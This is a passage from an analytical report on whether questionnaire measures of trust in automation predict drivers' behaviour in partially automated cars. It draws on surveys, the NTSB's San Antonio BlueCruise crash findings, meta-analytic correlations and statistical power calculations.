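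The survey measured five personality traits with only two statements each, and the measures of three traits were too unreliable to use. One of the discarded statements, "someone who is generally trusting", came closest to measuring dispositional trust, although it concerned trust in general rather than in machines. The survey therefore links secondary tasks to trust in the respondent's own car, which is mostly learned trust.

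### What drivers say they do

These answers are weaker evidence than video. Respondents first read that drivers of such cars must supervise them and watch the road, so some who text at the wheel would have been reluctant to say so. Others wouldn't know how many seconds they look at a screen, since few people keep track. People's answering styles may also account for part of the correlation between trust and second tasks.

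An earlier paper, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021), used a broader sample from the same survey. Respondents strongly agreed that they monitored the car most of the time (4.34 out of 5). Only 1 per cent said that they rarely monitored the road, and another 1 per cent that they slept. Even so, more respondents reported texting, making calls and eating under partial automation than in manual driving. These figures may well be too low, for the reasons above, but it is impossible to tell from the survey by how much.

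The Utah drivers' reports were hard to reconcile. Among the 20 who completed every survey during the trial, agreement with doing more unrelated activities while the car drove itself rose from 2.60 to 3.25, and agreement with being "totally focused on the road" rose from 3.90 to 4.10. Both trends were significant. *Automated driving experiences, attention, and intentions following extensive on-road usage* (Sanbonmatsu, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this part of the trial, lists increasing inattention among its main findings, but one could equally cite the drivers' reports of growing focus. Perhaps they did more unrelated activities but chose safer moments for them, or perhaps people just like to say they are "totally focused" when they drive.

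### Why owners are a difficult group to study

Owners' trust is also hard to interpret. People who already trust machines are probably more likely to pay for automation, and after buying it they may rate it well partly to justify the expense, a bias that Strayer and colleagues point out. Trust also changes with use. The Utah drivers had not bought their cars, yet their average trust rose from 3.25 to 3.75 in under two months, and Beggiato's drivers showed a similar rise with adaptive cruise control.

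Suppose Ruth trusts her car a lot and often reads messages in it. Her trust may have led her to read them. Or she may have started reading out of habit, found that nothing went wrong, and so come to trust the car. She may also claim to trust it because that makes her reading seem reasonable. A survey at one point in time would show the same correlation between trust and reading in all three cases.

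A structural equation model does not establish which variable causes which, because the researchers choose the direction of each arrow. In 2021, Nordhoff and colleagues treated perceived safety as a cause of trust. In 2023, they treated the two as separate causes of behaviour, and both models fitted answers from the same survey.

Selection can also hide a real effect of disposition. In a hypothetical example, general trust correlates at 0.30 with looking away among all drivers, and only people with above-average general trust buy the car. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation among owners will be only about 0.19, because owners vary less in trust than drivers as a whole.

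Trust also affects when a single owner uses the automation. In the 2023 analysis, 76 per cent of respondents said that they switched it off when they did not trust it, so their automated driving consists largely of moments when they did. Lending cars to people who have never used automation, as the Utah team did, removes the effect of trust on who buys the cars, but not its effect on when drivers use the automation. People who volunteer for such trials may also be more trusting than average.

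### A crash in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E struck a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a Texas motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and that overreliance on the automation led to the distraction.

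The investigators had unusually detailed evidence of where the driver looked, because BlueCruise uses a camera to monitor the driver's gaze. The car stored these glances from the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. At 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, the car had warned him to look back at the road, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. But it issued no warning in the last five seconds and classified him as attentive, because any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more reset its timer.

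The driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station and had seen only "a black thing". He later told Ford's representatives that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, which the gaze record contradicts. He declined an NTSB interview. The road was lit and straight, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver, some way ahead of him, had changed lanes in time.

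This evidence strongly suggests that he was distracted. It doesn't by itself show that overreliance caused the distraction, since people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually. To test that, investigators would need to know whether he looked away less when driving manually, but Ford's system records gaze only while BlueCruise is on. NTSB relied instead on the pattern of glances, the earlier warnings and signs that he understood the system, such as the fact that he had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles.

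The driver may not have understood that above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. This limitation is not in the owner's manual. If he expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle, he was relying on it too much, but the mistake may have come from what he had been told and experienced in this car rather than from a general trust in machines.

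The finding of overreliance describes the driver's conduct on one evening. Unlike the earlier example with four drivers and two cars, this case involved one driver, one car and one occasion, so NTSB could not separate a lasting tendency from the effect of the car or the moment. He was not given a trust questionnaire, and his Texas record showed no earlier crashes or moving violations. The gaze-warning records began about 25 minutes before the crash, and the only two warnings that NTSB reports came in the last half minute. He may simply have become absorbed in finding the charging station. However, a timer that resets so easily would have missed many shorter lapses earlier in the trip.

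Investigators also see only the drivers who crash. Many others probably look at their screens in much the same way but never come upon a stopped car. To show that this driver was unusually prone to complacency, researchers would have to compare his glances with those of other drivers over many trips, preferably in more than one car.

The NTSB did not need to establish a trait, because its task was to find the probable cause and prevent similar crashes. It named overreliance again in a Philadelphia crash eight days later. The driver in that crash was also impaired by alcohol and going 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB's recommendations included having Ford's monitoring system add up short glances away from the road over a longer period. Such a system would warn any driver who kept looking at the screen, regardless of how much they trusted machines.

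## How much a questionnaire score can say about a driver's behaviour

A carmaker that wants to use trust questionnaires needs to know how closely scores correlate with behaviour. Single experiments with a few dozen drivers give very uncertain estimates, so it helps to pool them. Researchers have pooled studies of automation in general and found a low average correlation. It is low partly because of how they measure trust and behaviour, and better studies could improve those measurements.

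### The average correlation

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, meaning behaviour such as switching the automation on or following its advice. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

In an earlier version of the review, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) averaged correlations between trust and dependence from 14 articles and got 0.15, which means that the two shared about 2 per cent of their variation. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

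Much of that range is probably noise. The 0.71 came from six people, and the same article reported −0.16 from six people. Given the sample sizes, chance alone would produce more than half of the variation among the 25 correlations in the table. The rest may reflect real differences between tasks, so 0.15 does not necessarily apply to every machine.

Patton analysed monitoring separately and found a stronger link. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from just three correlations. Two came from the 35 drivers in the 2016 simulator experiment (−0.25 for dispositional trust and −0.27 for situational trust), and the third, −0.41, came from six people. Weighting the three by sample size gives an average of −0.27.

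The correlation of −0.25 is one of very few figures that link drivers' general trust to their gaze. Because the sample was 35 drivers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.54 and 0.09.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid that was right about 88 per cent of the time advised them which way to turn. Trust correlated at 0.45 with how often students followed the advice. This is one of the higher figures in this literature, although the researchers called it surprisingly low. Patton had already counted the same correlation from an earlier report of what appears to be the same experiment, so it is not new evidence.

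The 0.45 may be unreliable for two reasons. After the task, students answered five questions, including whether they had followed the advice. If the trust score included that question, the researchers partly correlated behaviour with people's own reports of it. They also label a correlation of 0.36 as not significant. It would be significant with 72 people, so they may have calculated it from fewer.

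Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, came closer to testing a trait. Seventeen US Army aviators completed Jessup and colleagues' adapted scale of general trust, then did four five-minute rounds of simulated flight tasks. They could hand any task to automation and, after each round, rated their trust in it on Jian's scale. Aviators with more general trust also trusted this system more (*p* = 0.047), but neither score predicted how long they left the automation on.

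Workload and the type of task did predict how the aviators used automation. They followed more of the system's prompts to use it when their workload was high, and they handed over tracking and resource management more readily than communications. Ranes and colleagues describe a gap between belief and behaviour, which may be real, but a study of 17 people would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about four times in five.

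Driving studies are also inconsistent. Ebinger and colleagues cite several that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and others that did not.

### When the automation improves

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments in which researchers varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Pharmer and colleagues expressed this as effect sizes, and the effect on trust was more than twice the effect on dependence. If a software update improved the lane keeping in Ruth's model of car and raised owners' average trust by 0.6 standard deviations, the amount they leave to the car might rise by about 0.3 standard deviations.

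This result concerns averages, which can rise together even if trust doesn't predict which people depend on the automation most. After the update, every owner might have trusted and used the car more, while the most trusting owners still used it no more than the rest. The same applies to Ebinger's drivers, who on average trusted the car less and took over more in the rain.

Behaviour may change less than trust because other things also affect it. People have a reason to rely on an aid when a problem is hard, but they also have a reason not to, because the aid makes more mistakes on hard problems. In a second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, with 56 students, the aid's mistakes seem to have mattered more. Students followed its advice 81 per cent of the time on easy problems and 64 per cent on hard ones.

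The two-to-one ratio is also an average, so it may not hold in every setting. A qualitative review, *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, found that when reported trust falls, reliance does not consistently fall by a similar amount. A campaign that made drivers' questionnaire answers more sceptical might therefore change their driving much less, or not at all.

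### A general attitude and one particular act

Ajzen and Fishbein, whose framework Lee and See borrowed, argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts an act best when both concern the same action, object, setting and time. A statement such as "Automated systems generally work well" matches none of these if the act is reading a message in a particular car on a wet Tuesday evening.

A health study shows how much the match can matter. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) gave people in Britain a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then received advice from an AI system and chose again. For 146 of them, the advice differed from their first choice, so the researchers could see who switched to follow it.

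| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with following the advice |
|---|---|
| Trust in this piece of advice | 0.35 |
| Trust in the system (Jian's scale) | 0.24 |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 |

The correlations fall as the questions become more general. The difference between 0.35 and 0.07 is much larger than chance would usually produce, even allowing for the overlap between the two questionnaires, but the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 could be due to chance. However, participants answered all three questionnaires after making their choice. Someone who had just followed the advice had a reason to say they trusted it, and that would inflate the correlation for the most specific questionnaire most.

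In this study, general trust correlated at 0.53 with trust in the advice, which correlated at 0.35 with behaviour. If general trust affected behaviour only through trust in the advice, we would expect the two to correlate at about 0.19 (0.53 × 0.35). The observed correlation was 0.07, though the sample is too small to rule out 0.19.

A trust questionnaire also doesn't measure how confident people are in their own abilities. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in doing the task by hand. A driver may trust her car a great deal and still steer, because she trusts her own driving more. Adding a few questions about self-confidence would be an easy way to test whether measuring it improves predictions of drivers' behaviour.

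Even a well-matched attitude can't predict a single act very well. In the ship experiment, the same students, with the same general trust, followed correct advice to turn right 82 per cent of the time but correct advice to turn left only 61 per cent of the time, because turning left broke a navigation rule they had learned.

### What unreliable measures do to a correlation

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the errors are unrelated, then

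observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure).

Take the CPRS trust subscale, with its alpha of 0.38, and a gaze measure with a reliability of 0.80. If the underlying tendencies correlate at 0.40, the researcher should expect

0.40 × √(0.38 × 0.80) = 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22.

Measurement error reduces the observed correlation by nearly half when the CPRS subscale is used. Even if the two tendencies were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55. A true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.22, compared with 0.31 using the AICP-R's Monitoring scale (alpha 0.77). A researcher who finds no correlation with an unreliable subscale has therefore learned little about complacency.

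Researchers pay less attention to the reliability of the behavioural measure than to that of the questionnaire, although it is often lower. Where a driver looks during one trip depends on the traffic, the phone and how tired she is. If gaze on one trip correlates at only 0.40 with gaze on another, the formula for alpha given earlier, applied to trips instead of questionnaire items, gives the average of five trips a reliability of 0.77. A true correlation of 0.40 between gaze and the Monitoring scale would then appear as 0.31, instead of the 0.22 expected from one trip.

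This solution can't be used for surprise failures, because each driver can face only one. Reaction times to a staged failure will therefore tend to correlate weakly with even a good questionnaire.

Measurement error can explain only part of the low average correlation in Patton's review. If the trust scores had a reliability of 0.70 and the behaviour measures only 0.50, correcting for measurement error would raise the average from 0.15 to about 0.25. To reach 0.40, the two reliabilities would have to average below 0.40, which is implausibly poor for most trust scales.

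The corrected figure is also of little use to a carmaker, because it describes how the tendencies would correlate if researchers could measure them perfectly. Anyone who uses a questionnaire to make decisions about drivers has only their actual scores, which include measurement error.

### Too few drivers

With 35 drivers, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to pass the usual significance test. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of that size will find a significant result only about one time in five. The number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance is roughly

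*n* = 3 + (2.80 / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

For a true correlation of 0.20, *z* is 0.203 and *n* is 194. For Patton's average of 0.15, *n* is about 347. Few researchers can test that many people in a driving simulator, but several laboratories could do it together if they agreed on one questionnaire and one measure of gaze.

Small samples also exaggerate the results that get published. If 100 teams each tested 35 drivers and the true correlation were 0.20, about 21 teams would get a significant result. Those teams would all have found correlations of at least 0.33, with an average of about 0.42, twice the true value. If only they published, the effect would look consistent and fairly strong to a reader.

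An exaggerated correlation can lead later studies to recruit too few drivers. A team that expected a correlation of 0.42 would calculate that it needed only 42 drivers, but if the true correlation were 0.20, it would have about a one in four chance of detecting it. Failing to detect it might seem to contradict the earlier work, even though both results are to be expected when the correlation is weak.

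There are signs of selective reporting in this literature, but researchers clearly did publish some nonsignificant results. One article in Patton's table gave a significant correlation of 0.31 with reliance but no figure for the correlation with compliance, which was not significant. The review excluded other articles because they lacked the necessary statistics. But about two thirds of the 25 correlations in the table are too weak to be significant in their samples. The true average may be somewhat below 0.15, but there is no good reason to think it is zero.

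### Picking out risky drivers

To see what a correlation of 0.20 means for individual drivers, suppose that 100 drivers have high trust scores, 100 have low ones, and half of the 200 look away from the road too much.

| | Looks away too much | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 60 | 40 |
| Low score | 40 | 60 |

A carmaker that acted on the high scores would find 60 of the 100 drivers it was looking for, compared with 50 if it tossed a coin. It would miss the other 40 and single out 40 drivers who were doing nothing wrong.

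The display slightly overstates the difference because it assumes that the correlation of 0.20 is between the two yes-or-no categories. If the correlation is instead between the full range of scores and of time spent looking away, and both follow a bell curve, splitting each at the median gives about 56 against 44.

Most screening would aim to find a small group of drivers. Suppose a carmaker wants to find the 100 drivers out of 1,000 who look away from the road most, and picks the 100 with the highest trust scores. If the correlation between trust scores and looking away were 0.20, the carmaker would find about 17 of them, compared with 10 if it chose at random. It would miss the other 83 and pick 83 drivers outside that group instead. Even with a correlation of 0.40, it would find only about 27.

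It would be hard to justify refusing anyone a hands-free feature, or charging them more for insurance, on such odds. A questionnaire used for these decisions would probably predict behaviour even less well, because people would have a reason to shade their answers, unlike the participants in the studies behind these scales. For example, anyone who wants the feature can see that they should disagree with "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time".

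Tailored warnings are easier to defend, but only if they come earlier than the standard warning. Warning high scorers a second earlier would annoy some careful drivers, whereas warning low scorers a second later would remove protection from people who may need it. At a correlation of 0.20, there will be many such people. A sensible design would therefore never warn anyone later than the standard time.

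A driver-monitoring camera records the behaviour that the carmaker wants to predict, in the car in question and over many trips. After a week or two, a driver's recorded glances would very likely predict her behaviour the following week better than her questionnaire answers would. The questionnaire has an advantage only before the first drive, when there is no record. At that point, it could help a dealer decide who should get a longer introduction to the system, where a wrong guess wastes perhaps half an hour.

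### Small differences across many drivers

Defenders of such questionnaires can reply that a weak correlation still matters when there are enough people, and they are partly right. Suppose 10,000 of a carmaker's 100,000 owners look away dangerously often, and the carmaker has 20,000 places on a training course that cures half of the dangerous drivers who take it. If it chooses owners at random, it will reach 2,000 of the dangerous drivers and cure 1,000. If it chooses the highest scorers on a questionnaire that correlates at 0.20 with looking away, it will reach about 3,100 and cure about 1,550.

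Those 550 extra drivers justify using a six-item questionnaire, which costs almost nothing. But selection helps only because training places are limited. Training everyone would cure 5,000. If the course were a ten-minute video, or if the carmaker could instead send a better gaze warning to every car, choosing drivers by questionnaire would do more harm than good because it would leave out most of the dangerous ones.

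The calculation also assumes that the correlation between general trust and drivers' gaze is about 0.20, which nobody has established. If it were 0.07, as in the health study, the same questionnaire would pick out only about 2,350 dangerous drivers, and the gain would fall to roughly 180.

A better argument for taking trust seriously across large groups is that everyone's trust can change at once. A low correlation between trust and behaviour across individual drivers is weak evidence of what would happen then. In the Munich experiment with 40 drivers, what people heard before the drive delayed their takeovers by more than a second on average. A misleading advertisement could have a similar effect on a whole population of drivers, including those whose general trust in machines is low.
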